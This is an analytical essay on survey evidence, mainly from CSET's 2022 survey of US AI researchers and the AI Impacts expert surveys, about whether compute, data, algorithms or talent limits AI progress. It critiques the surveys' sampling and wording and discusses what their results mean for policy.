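# What AI researchers believe drives progress: survey evidence on compute, data and talent, and its use in policy

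## Compute, data, algorithms and talent: what a survey can ask about them

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth over time in what AI systems can do, or a fall in the cost of having them do it. It depends on inputs, which are the things AI research uses or builds on, such as computing power, data, researchers' work and funding. Economists and engineers have tried to measure how much each input contributed. Others have surveyed or interviewed AI researchers, on the reasonable assumption that people who regularly lack chips, clean data or skilled colleagues have some idea which shortage limits their work most.

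Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes AI as a strategic technology that governments try to promote at home and constrain among adversaries. Governments can buy computers for universities, block chip exports, open public datasets, fund doctorates or loosen visa rules. They don't have enough money or political attention to do all of these, so officials choose among them based partly on what they believe about the inputs to AI progress.

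### The AI triad and the people behind it

Nearly all current AI is machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples, while older systems followed rules written by people. Ben Buchanan summarized machine learning for policymakers in CSET's 2020 paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called computing power, algorithms and data the AI triad, a division computer scientists had long used among themselves.

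Computing power, or compute, is the processing used to train, test or run AI systems. People measure it in operations, money or GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the usual AI chip, running for one hour. Data is the material a system learns from. Algorithms are the procedures that turn the data into a working model. Algorithmic progress means improving these procedures so that they reach the same performance with less compute or data.

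Buchanan's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict the next word, and ran it on high-performance computers for days. GPT-3 needed the data, the algorithm and the computing power, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the result is due to each.

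*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that compute, data and algorithms all require human capital. Talent, meaning the people who do AI research and engineering and their skills, is therefore not a separate part of the triad. People label the training data, and this work supported an industry worth an estimated $5 billion in 2023. People also write the algorithms. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, needed about as much data and compute as researchers already had, so the advance came from the people who thought of it.

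These inputs overlap, which makes a questionnaire hard to draft. If "better algorithms" and "more researchers" are separate answers, a respondent thinking of the Transformer could reasonably choose either, because researchers develop algorithms. Funding overlaps even more, since it pays for all the other inputs.

Compute and talent have also begun to overlap, because AI systems now do part of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model better algorithms as coming from human labour, the abilities of existing AI models, compute for running experiments, and compute for running the models that help with the research. A company that pays for this last kind of compute is in effect buying research labour. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns in the subject is how AI companies divide their research spending between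 people, data and types of compute.

### When an input binds

A project can use a lot of an input without being short of it. The input that matters for a decision is the binding constraint, which is the one whose shortage currently limits the project. Adding more of the other inputs helps little while that shortage lasts.

The use of binding constraints as a guide to policy comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to handing poor countries long lists of reforms. They assigned each distortion in an economy a number, λ, for the welfare that a small reduction in it would add, leaving aside side effects on the other distortions. A constraint that does not bind has a λ of zero. Nobody can list every distortion or work out every side effect, so they advised governments to act where λ looks largest, which need not be where the distortion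 itself is largest. A country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from lifting the tax if its firms see little worth investing in. Similarly, a high price or a long queue for chips does not show how much research one more GPU-hour would add.

Can a single input hold up AI research at all? Only if the others cannot stand in for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out with a standard formula from economics:

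F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is compute for research, L is researchers' labour and γ is the weight on compute. The important term is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is zero, the scarcer input alone determines F.

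Whitfill and Wu fitted the formula to 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages and chip-rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58. With equal weights and equal starting amounts, doubling compute alone would then raise research effort by about 47%. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, reasoning that a larger flagship model needs larger tests. This gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, doubling compute alone adds nothing to research effort.

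The data are not enough to show which of these two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. They concede that this assumption treats the number of frontier experiments as nearly constant, which could make the estimate based on those experiments badly wrong. Researchers' own reports of what slows their work are therefore useful, even if they are weaker evidence than financial accounts and prices.

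The input that most limits research can also differ between organisations. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treat research output as the joint product of knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort. They found that large firms publish AI papers mainly with elite universities, and suggested that this is because the firms have compute and private datasets and the universities have trained scientists.

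### Five questions in one

The question "What drives AI progress?" can mean at least five things: what drove the whole field in the past, what will drive it next, what limits a researcher's own project, what that researcher would buy with more money, and which input a government is best placed to act on. People often confuse these questions, but the honest answers to them can be very different.

Suppose Ana leads a university group of four that builds speech recognition for a language with few recordings. The group has 200 hours of transcribed speech, and its system gets 30% of words wrong. A national broadcaster has another 2,000 transcribed hours, which would cut the error rate to about 18%, but its contracts with performers forbid it to share the recordings at any price. The group uses 20,000 of the 30,000 GPU-hours the university allots it each year, and its budget is $300,000.

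| Question | Ana's answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| What drove the field over the past decade? | Compute | She watched companies cut error rates in English by training ever larger models |
| What will drive it over the next decade? | Algorithms | She thinks companies have used most of the recorded speech they can get, so methods that need less will win |
| What limits her own project? | Data | The archive would remove 12 points of error; her 10,000 spare GPU-hours would remove none |
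| What would she buy with another $300,000? | Talent | Two engineers could take off perhaps 3 points by working the existing 200 hours harder |
| Which input can the government best act on? | Compute | A ministry can buy chips within a year; new copyright law or a new cohort of PhDs takes five |

Ana's answers don't contradict each other. But a ministry that heard only her views on the past decade and on government action would buy her more chips, even though a third of her current allotment sits idle. She would also buy something other than what limits her project, because money can't buy what she lacks.

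Real statements that seem to conflict can differ in the same way. Buchanan, who joined the Biden administration in 2021, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2025) that events had confirmed his belief that computing power is central. That view is about the field, especially its largest systems, and it can be entirely right even if most research groups lack something else.

Answers about one's own project have a further weakness because researchers choose their projects. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), the paper on CSET's 2022 survey of US AI researchers, quotes a respondent who would love more compute but is "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". If a shortage of chips steered someone away from a topic years ago, their answer to a question about current obstacles won't show it.

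Which input governments can best act on depends largely on the tools they have. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. Micah Musser, a co-author of the CSET survey, wrote in The Hill that policymakers may avoid talent policies because these can be politically charged or slow, unlike buying GPUs or keeping others from buying them. Both points are about convenience, and an input that is convenient to control may not be the one that research lacks. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of what a ministry can do well. The closest question in the CSET survey asked which resources they would find useful for the government to provide, which measures demand.

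### Four ways of asking

The simplest format is separate rating, in which respondents judge each input on its own scale. Gelles and colleagues used it to ask how important compute, data and talent had been to the success of a project. It lets people say that several things mattered, which is usually true. But respondents don't have to give anything up to rate an input highly, so someone could call compute "very important" while leaving 10,000 GPU-hours unused. When the items are statements to agree with, some people also agree with almost anything. That inflates the ratings of all the items, so the differences between ratings are more reliable than their levels.

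A forced ranking makes respondents put the inputs in order, so nobody can put everything first. CSET's *Views of AI PhD Recipients on Resources to Build the Domestic Talent Pool* used rankings in a related setting. Rankings hide the size of the differences, however: a narrow preference looks the same as an overwhelming one, and a respondent who sees two inputs as equal must invent a difference. Alwin and Krosnick's *The measurement of values in surveys* compared ratings with rankings using answers from the 1980 General Social Survey, a large US poll. The two formats gave a similar order overall but a different picture of how individuals differ. The study was about personal values, so it applies only loosely here, but it suggests more caution about comparisons between kinds of researcher than about which input comes top on average.

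The research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016, asks people to imagine the past with less of one input to AI progress. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been if half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the past decade, for example, 500 researchers instead of 1,000. Other versions of the question halved funding, algorithmic progress or work on training datasets.

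Asking respondents to imagine half as much of an input gets closer to cause and effect than asking for a rating, but the survey did not halve every input in the same way. In the hardware version, respondents supposed that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5, when it had really fallen by a factor of 20. That is about half the fall on a logarithmic scale, but a fixed budget would buy only a quarter as much compute, whereas the researcher version leaves half the researchers. The answers cannot be read as shares of a whole, since the median losses for the five inputs added up to 220%. This total is possible because, when inputs work only in combination, losing half of any one can remove a large part of the result. The question is also hard to answer, because half as many researchers would presumably have had fewer ideas, and each respondent has to decide whether to count that.

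Small changes in wording can change such estimates a lot. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Although the two questions are similar, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

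Gelles and colleagues used a budget choice, telling respondents to imagine that the budget of their current or latest project had doubled and to name their first spending priority. Of the four formats, this one comes closest to measuring the value of a little more of each input, and it makes people choose between inputs. But prices affect the answers. A respondent may pass over compute because it is expensive, or because an employer already supplies it free. Data that no one will sell is left out altogether, as it was for Ana. Some of the disagreement between respondents may also come from the size of their budgets, since doubling a $300,000 budget pays for two engineers, while doubling a $300 million one pays for a new computing cluster.

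## The 2022 Georgetown survey of US researchers

CSET surveyed AI researchers at US institutions in mid-2022, mainly in June. Earlier surveys had collected expert forecasts of AI progress, and interview studies had covered why AI projects fail inside companies, but Rebecca Gelles and colleagues found no study that surveyed AI researchers directly about shortages in their own work. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita, who also worked on the survey, said they wanted to hear from the people doing the research because policymakers had dominated the discussion of what AI research lacks.

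CSET described the project as a collaboration with Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) published the results in April as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and Gelles and colleagues presented them again in 2024 at AAAI, a large AI conference. They concluded that a lack of skilled people or data limits most AI researchers more than a lack of compute does. For policy, CSET concluded that compute is no "all-purpose lever" for promoting AI progress.

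### Who received the survey and who answered

CSET built its sampling frame, the list of people it could contact, mostly from published research. It looked for authors who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at a US institution. This produced 27,172 people with email addresses. Most of them were academics, so CSET used LinkedIn data to add people from industry who either worked as AI or machine learning engineers or held technical jobs at one of 46 AI start-ups. From a random selection of about 5,000 of these profiles, it found email addresses for 3,894 people.

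The questionnaire had 30 to 35 multiple-choice questions and one open question, and the median respondent finished it in eight minutes. CSET tested the questions in interviews with AI researchers, then sent pilot versions to three random samples of 500 people in late spring. It made no substantive changes after the pilots, so it also counted the pilot responses. A screening question excluded anyone who did not "build, develop, study, or maintain" AI systems at least some of the time.

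CSET received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of the people who completed the survey, 274 (67%) worked in academia, 120 (29%) in industry and 14 (3%) in government. Most of the industry group (84 people) worked at companies with more than 500 employees. Respondents could name several fields, and 151 chose computer vision, 143 natural language processing, 80 reinforcement learning and 72 robotics.

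Gelles and colleagues do not report how many people they invited or the response rate. Their sampling frame contained 31,066 addresses. If CSET wrote to all of them, the 533 responses represent a response rate of about 1.7%, or 1.3% counting only complete responses. For comparison, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 conference authors for its 2022 survey and received 738 responses, or 17%.

Answering questions at CSET's May 2023 webinar *How Important is Compute to the Future of AI*, Musser said that critics had raised the survey's low response rate several times, and that dead email addresses explained part of it. CSET knew that each address had once belonged to someone who published AI research, but it couldn't tell whether anyone still read the mail. He also argued that the number of responses matters much more than the rate, and said he knew of only one larger survey of AI researchers.

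Musser has a point about dead addresses, which can lower the response rate without distorting the results. But a large number of responses reduces only random error, not the bias that arises if the people who answer differ from those who don't. With 400 answers, the random error for a result near 50% is about 5 percentage points either way, which is good enough for most of CSET's comparisons.

About a fifth of CSET's respondents would spend extra money on compute first, but differences in who answered the survey could have biased that figure. If a third of the people on CSET's list held this view, but only 1% of them responded, against 2% of everyone else, they would make up a fifth of respondents. There is no evidence that this happened, and the bias could also go the other way, since researchers who are short of compute may be keener to fill in a survey about it. Dead addresses could also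 cause some bias. Academics who leave for a company often lose their university address, so CSET probably had more trouble reaching people who had moved into industry since 2016.

Musser's other defence was that the academics came from a wide range of universities. CSET matched 423 university email domains to a world ranking and found that 35% belonged to universities in the top 50, 27% to those ranked 51 to 200, and 32% to lower-ranked ones. However, Gelles and colleagues say this set includes people they invited as well as people who answered, so it's unclear how well the split describes the respondents. CSET asked for little personal information to protect privacy, which Musser acknowledged prevented a thorough check.

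CSET also collected 47 responses by circulating the survey through networks. It left them out of the main analysis and reports that including them changes none of the core results. The questionnaire and analysis code are online, but the university's ethics rules prevent CSET from releasing the raw answers. Outsiders therefore can't reweight the sample or test other explanations.

### What researchers lacked in their own projects

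CSET asked respondents about the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to progress in their field and the one that had used the most compute. For 67%, these were the same project. This might suggest that compute helps produce important work, but some overlap is likely anyway because many researchers complete few large projects in five years.

Respondents then rated how important different inputs had been to the success of their most significant project. Ninety percent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data".

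This is the weakest evidence for the importance of talent, despite the size of the gap. The respondents were the talent, so they were partly rating themselves. The wording also favoured talent, because nearly every research project needs specialised skills, while many need only modest compute or publicly available data. A researcher whose project would have failed without its 500 GPU-hours could truthfully say that large amounts of compute were unimportant. So the 90% shows that researchers consider skill necessary, which few would dispute, but it doesn't show that they were short of it.

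Gelles and Kinoshita told AIhub that they had tested each of their research questions in several ways, and the other questions are less open to this criticism. When CSET asked respondents what they would spend money on first if their project budget doubled, 52% chose hiring, about a fifth chose more or better compute, and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data. This question made respondents choose between inputs, and saying they would hire someone else flatters them less than praising their own skills.

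The 52% for talent combines two answers, "hiring researchers" and "hiring more programmers or engineers", while compute had only one. This may have raised talent's total a little, but the gap between 52% and a fifth is large, and I expect most of it would remain with a different list of options.

CSET also asked how often, over the past two years, respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked each input. They had done all three more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. They had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of available researchers than for lack of compute, but Gelles and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two as reasons for revising a project (p = 0.773, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of a difference). Musser told the CSET webinar that compute was the least cited reason for all three,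 "by pretty substantial margins", which overstates the result for revisions.

CSET compared the answers about compute and data using tests meant for two separate groups of people, although the same people gave both sets of answers. This usually makes real differences harder to detect, so the differences CSET found are probably sound, but the apparent tie over revisions is less certain.

Compute shortages were still common. Of the respondents, 76% had at least "sometimes" revised a project because they lacked compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason. These figures would be consistent with researchers usually scaling a project down when compute is short, by training a smaller model or running fewer tests, and seldom abandoning it. A lack of data can be harder to work around, because a study that depends on patient records may be impossible without them.

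Scaling down a project can make it worse. One respondent wrote that reviewers often turn down papers for having too few experiments, when the researchers lacked the compute to run more. Counting rejected and abandoned projects misses this kind of loss, so it probably understates the harm from compute shortages compared with data shortages.

Gelles and colleagues take the 43% as a sign that some researchers have enough compute for the work they want to do. That is probably true of many in this group, but the 43% may also include people who had no expensive project to reject because they never seriously considered one.

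### What researchers thought drove the whole field

Respondents also rated how far they agreed that each of five factors had driven AI progress in general over the past decade, and how far they agreed that each would do so over the next. The table gives the percentages who strongly agreed.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% | −19 |
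| More or better data | 47% | 44% | −3 |
| Increased support for AI work | 33% | 42% | +9 |
| A larger number of researchers | 32% | 35% | +3 |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 |

Compute ranked first as a driver of AI progress over the past decade but fourth for the next decade, while algorithms rose from last to first. Only these two changes were statistically significant.

CSET asked respondents to rate five factors separately, not to pick a main driver, so they could strongly agree with all five. The percentages for the past decade add up to 202%, which means the average respondent strongly agreed with about two factors. The 59% who strongly agreed about computing power could therefore include people who thought algorithms mattered most. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, misread this figure when it wrote in a summary of the survey that 59% of respondents thought computing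 power had "primarily" driven AI progress.

The same applies to the 40% for the next decade. Many of the other 60% may have agreed, though not strongly, that compute would be important. Nor did compute come last, as Musser said in the CSET webinar. "More researchers" came last, at 35%, even though people cite the survey as evidence for the importance of talent. Respondents wanted to hire for their own projects, but relatively few strongly agreed that a larger research workforce would drive progress in the field.

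Part of the fall in compute's rating may also come from the scale. "Strongly agree" was the highest answer, so the 59% who chose it for the past could only repeat it or choose something lower for the future. For algorithms, 69% of respondents had room to move up to it. This limit can't be the whole explanation, because data also started fairly high, at 47%, and fell by only 3 points. But it weakens the finding by Gelles and colleagues that most respondents expected compute's role to stay the same or decrease. Someone who strongly agreed both times would appear to expect no change, even if they thought compute would matter far more than before.

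Researchers also have a personal stake in algorithms, because inventing them is their job. CSET acknowledged this problem in its 2023 report, in a passage that Gilbert + Tobin quote. It wrote that researchers tend to find progress from computing power alone less interesting than progress that needs their own creativity, and that this may have influenced their forecasts. It added that more compute often beats more ingenuity, a "bitter lesson" that researchers may not have fully absorbed.

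Musser had a separate reason to doubt that compute would keep driving AI progress as it had. In an earlier CSET report, he and a co-author projected that if the compute used for the largest models kept growing on trend, training a single model would cost as much as US GDP by about 2026. He concluded that either progress would slow or researchers would have to rely more on efficient methods.

He was right that the trend could not last. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used by the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, and growth has since been slower. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) puts the doubling time for notable AI models at roughly five months, which is still more than a fivefold increase every year. Researchers may well have needed better algorithms over this period, but companies also kept adding compute.

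### Does the conclusion about compute hold?

CSET's conclusion is about how many researchers face each shortage, and it counts every respondent equally, however much they contribute to the field. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute currently limits progress towards more general models, but say this affects "a small minority of AI researchers". If that minority produces most of the progress people care about, compute could be the main limit on AI progress even though most researchers are short of something else.

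The survey contains little evidence about this minority. At most 120 of the people who completed it worked in industry, and Gelles and colleagues report the size of their employers but not the names. Some may have worked at frontier labs such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but too few industry researchers responded to give a reliable picture of those labs. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey were academics. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

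Frontier labs also spend very differently from the way CSET's respondents said they would. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from an AI policy think tank, cites a news report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. This doesn't directly contradict the survey, because OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers and its total spending doesn't show what it would buy with the next dollar. Still, it would be risky to assume that OpenAI's researchers share the average academic's priorities. In a later interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5.

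Tim Hwang of the Institute for Progress, who moderated the CSET webinar, raised a version of this objection with Musser. He suggested that language models were the most important breakthrough in AI and needed enormous amounts of compute, so perhaps the government should concentrate on what they need. Musser questioned how strategically valuable language models were. He also said that US science agencies don't usually decide in advance which basic research matters most, but fund many kinds of work and let industry expand whatever proves useful.

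That is a reasonable argument for funding a variety of university research, but it doesn't show what drives AI progress, because a government can have good reasons to support research that contributes little to the most capable systems.

Musser also suggested why officials in Washington hear so much about compute. Researchers who already use a lot of it worry most about getting more, and he suspected that many of them work at elite universities with good political connections. He called this speculative and acknowledged the possible objection that these researchers know better than others which work is valuable.

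The survey's timing is another problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about five months after most respondents had answered. Language models then attracted far more attention, which very likely affected what researchers wanted to work on or how much compute they needed.

Musser addressed the excitement about ChatGPT in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, an article in The Hill. He pointed out that most graphs of rising compute use rely on a single database of notable models. About 75% of the latest 25 models in it with compute figures were language models, but far fewer than three-quarters of AI researchers worked on language modelling. The graphs therefore showed rapid growth in one part of the field. His argument was a fair description of AI research when CSET ran its survey, in which slightly more respondents worked on computer vision than on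 language. It is a weaker guide to later years, since researchers could move into language modelling after seeing what the models could do.

An April 2024 survey, *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), gives some idea of how academics felt about compute after ChatGPT. In it, 66% of respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at 3 out of 5 or lower. The typical academic could use four GPUs for days at a time, or 672 GPU-hours over a full week. The organisers recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so researchers with complaints about compute may have been more likely to take part. A score of 3 is also the middle of the scale and could mean a respondent was fairly content. Because the survey was about compute budgets, it can't show whether compute had overtaken talent or data as the main shortage.

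The most serious difficulty is that researchers choose projects they have enough compute for. A doctoral student in 2019 whose department had only four GPUs might have given up on large language models and worked on detecting rare diseases in medical scans instead. If she were asked in 2022 what limited her research, she would have correctly answered that she needed more labelled scans.

Publication records suggest that academic teams produce a smaller share of research as machine learning uses more compute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers about 1.2 million publications in 25 areas of machine learning from 2012 to 2021. When compute-related terms in an area's abstracts rose by 10%, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. In language modelling, it fell by 2.76%. Academic labs' share of the most compute-intensive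 notable models also fell, from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s.

Some academics adapted by studying models that companies had already trained. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, about BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. An academic working on BERT could study a large model without paying to train one, and so might report little need for more compute.

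These patterns don't prove that a lack of compute pushed academics out of expensive topics. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academics have more varied interests than companies and may see less scientific value in small improvements to well-studied methods. Universities also often lack the specialist engineers who run large computing clusters. CSET would count this as a shortage of talent, which buying more chips would not fix.

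Gelles and Kinoshita largely accept that researchers adapt to the compute they have. They told AIhub that the results surprised them because they had expected researchers to put compute above everything else. After talking to researchers, they concluded that academics without much compute had already settled into subfields and projects that didn't need much. They added that more compute might still benefit the next group of researchers and might make it possible to solve problems that are currently out of reach.

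The survey is therefore better evidence about researchers' current projects than about what they would choose to work on with more resources. If a university doubled its compute, many of its current researchers might have little use for the extra capacity, but its next doctoral students might choose different topics because of it.

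## The AI Impacts surveys: progress with half of each input

Researchers who fit their projects to the compute they have may still have a good idea of how cheaper chips affected the rest of the field. That knowledge is relevant to the AI Impacts question, which is about how the whole field would have progressed over a past decade with less of each input.

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median estimates were that the decade's AI progress would have been 60% lower if the price of computing had fallen less, and 25% lower with half as much researcher effort. These estimates are not directly comparable because the two questions assumed reductions of different sizes. On one reasonable conversion to a common scale, hardware ranks third among the inputs instead of first.

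### Who took part

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey with three collaborators and published it as the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Its 352 respondents had all recently published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML. In 2022, AI Impacts drew its 738 respondents from a random half of the previous year's authors at the same conferences. That survey ran from mid-June to early August, so it overlapped with CSET's.

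For the October 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals and paid them $50 each. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working email addresses. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people with strong opinions about chips had no special reason to take part.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 results. Grace, Stewart and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025.

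These surveys had a better sample than CSET's, with much higher response rates and authors from outside the US. But they may also have too few company researchers. Grace and colleagues found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered the 2023 survey as among those who didn't.

Far fewer people answered the questions about inputs than took the surveys. In 2016, AI Impacts gave participants three of the five questions at random and received 333 answers in total, which means about 111 people answered. Only three in ten of them saw any given pair of questions, such as hardware and researchers. Most comparisons between inputs therefore compare different people's opinions.

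AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces a fourth survey, from 2024. That survey probably asked the same five questions, because Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the surveys have used "almost entirely identical questions every year", apart from additions and small edits. But the overview of the 2024 survey gives no results for those five questions, so this is unconfirmed.

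### What they answered

The table gives the median loss of progress for each question. For 2023, Grace and colleagues chart the results and describe their order, but don't state the medians.

| What respondents imagined | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% (71 answers) | 25% | Among the two smallest losses |
| Computing costs falling 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% (64 answers) | 60% | Largest loss |
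| Half the work on training datasets | 40% (71 answers) | 50% | In between |
| Half the funding | 40% (68 answers) | 35% | In between |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% (59 answers) | 50% | Among the two smallest losses |

Hardware ranked first or joint first in each survey, and researcher effort ranked last or close to it. Algorithms fell the most, from joint first in 2016 to near the bottom in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out by then, and some researchers may have concluded from them that scaling mattered more than new ideas.

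The medians changed by at most 10 points between 2016 and 2022, which is too little to interpret. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points (only a guess), random error could move the median of 65 answers by about 8 points either way.

The 2022 order mostly matches how CSET's respondents rated the drivers of the past decade. The main exception is algorithms, which came last in CSET's survey and joint second in this one.

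The low figure for researchers is compatible with the preference for hiring in CSET's survey. If five teams are pursuing the same idea, the field loses little when two disappear, even though each team would like another engineer.

### Putting hardware on the same scale

The researcher question describes a decade with half as many researchers throughout, while in the hardware question the reduction starts at zero and is large by the end.

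Suppose the price of computing fell steadily for ten years, so that in reality a dollar bought about 4.5 times as much compute after five years as at the start, and 20 times as much after ten. In the imagined history, it bought about 2.2 times as much after five years and 5 times as much after ten. Compute was therefore twice as expensive as in reality at the halfway point and four times as expensive at the end. Its geometric average price over the decade was twice the real average.

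Comparing this with half the researchers requires a rule that connects inputs to progress. One simple choice is a power rule:

P = cXᵃ

Here P is progress, X is the amount of the input, and c and a are constants. Under this rule, every halving of the input leaves the same fraction of progress. The 60% loss in the 2022 survey leaves 40%. If we use the fourfold price gap at the end, compute has halved twice, and each halving leaves √0.4, or about 63%, of progress, a loss of 37%. If we use the average gap, compute has halved only once, and the loss per halving is still 60%.

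A third option is to count all the compute a lab could have bought over the decade. With the same budget every year, it would have bought about 39% as much. This is less than half because the price gap is widest in the years when a dollar buys the most. The reduction equals 1.35 halvings, each reducing progress by about 49%.

| How to measure the missing compute | Share left | Loss per halving, 2016 | Loss per halving, 2022 | Hardware's place in 2022 |
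|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price at the end of the period | 25% | 29% | 37% | Third, after datasets and algorithms |
| Total bought on a constant budget | 39% | 40% | 49% | Almost level with datasets and algorithms |
| Average price over the period | 50% | 50% | 60% | First |

The 2016 ranking depends even more on which hardware price is used. Hardware ties with algorithms for first place under the average price, but comes last, just below researcher effort, under the final price.

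There are good arguments for using either the average or the final price of hardware. The average price most closely matches the other questions, which halve an input throughout the decade. The final price makes more sense for the largest language models, because developers trained them late in the period and would have paid nearly the full fourfold difference. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents which price they had in mind, so we can't tell from the survey whether they thought hardware mattered most.

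The power rule may also be wrong. Many AI researchers think of progress as roughly logarithmic in compute, with each doubling adding about the same amount. Under a logarithmic rule, a fivefold fall in hardware prices would have produced 54% as much progress as a twentyfold fall, so the loss would have been at most 46%, even if cheaper hardware had been the only source of progress. Yet at least half of the 2022 respondents estimated a loss of 60% or more.

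Those respondents must have reasoned in some other way. They may have thought that deep learning became practical only once chips were cheap enough, so slower price falls would have delayed it and everything after it. Or they may have guessed quickly without any rule in mind, which seems likely for many people answering a long survey.

### The other questions don't match either

In the algorithm question, AI Impacts suggested that respondents imagine conceptual insights arriving half as often. This halves a result of research, whereas the researcher question halves the effort that goes into it. A government cannot buy insights directly, so it would have to fund researchers without knowing whether they would produce any.

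Under the power rule, the 2022 median answer about researchers implies that research effort would have to fall by about 81% to halve overall progress. Halving algorithmic progress may therefore be a far bigger change than halving the number of researchers, so the higher figure for algorithms (50%, against 25% for researchers) doesn't show that algorithms matter more than the people who develop them.

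The dataset question mixes effort and results. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine half as much work on making datasets larger and more available, and said this could mean, for example, half as many datasets, or existing ones that were "substantially smaller or lower quality". A respondent who pictured half as many datasets might have expected little harm to progress, since researchers could have shared the remaining ones. Another who pictured a much worse version of ImageNet, the labelled image collection behind many early advances in deep learning, might have expected a lot of harm.

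Because funding buys both researchers and compute, halving it should reduce progress more than halving either alone. The power rule implies a combined reduction of 53% using the 2022 median for researchers and the lowest of the three conversions for hardware, or 70% using the highest conversion. Respondents estimated that halving funding would reduce progress by only 35%.

Part of this difference could be real, because labs with half the money would cut their least useful spending first, and some research needs little funding. But a gap of at least 18 points also suggests that respondents did not work out how less money would affect hiring and computing. The funding answer fits better with the lower estimates for hardware, though this is weak evidence because different people answered different questions.

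### Wording and misunderstandings

The 2016 questions included example answers, which may have influenced the results. For researcher effort, AI Impacts told participants to write 50 if they thought progress was proportional to the number of researchers, or 20 if they expected a loss of only 20%. For hardware, the examples were 75 and 20. The median answers were 30 for researchers and 50 for hardware, each close to halfway between the examples for that question. If participants used the examples as a guide, their answers would have been higher for hardware than for researchers whatever they believed.

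The examples can't fully explain the answers, because the other three questions gave 20 as their only example and their median answers were 40 or 50. AI Impacts' write-up of the 2022 survey doesn't show any examples, although it describes almost all the questions as identical to those of 2016.

The time period in the hardware question is also unclear in the later surveys. The 2016 question gave a twentyfold fall in price over "the last 10 years". The published wording for 2022 and 2023 is "the last n years", while the other questions still refer to a decade. A respondent who assumed the price fell over 15 years would have been comparing different periods.

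Grace and colleagues suspected that some people had misunderstood the question, because for every input they received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. An answer of 100% for researcher effort means that half the researchers would have achieved nothing in ten years, which is hard to believe. An answer of 0% is easier to defend if you think much research is duplication.

Some respondents may have given the progress that would remain instead of the progress lost. Someone who expected a 25% loss would then write 75, and someone who expected no loss would write 100. Reversed answers would pull all the medians towards 50 and make the inputs look more alike than respondents thought they were. Grace and colleagues excluded no answers to these questions in 2023, since 0 and 100 are both valid.

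### Do the answers count against compute?

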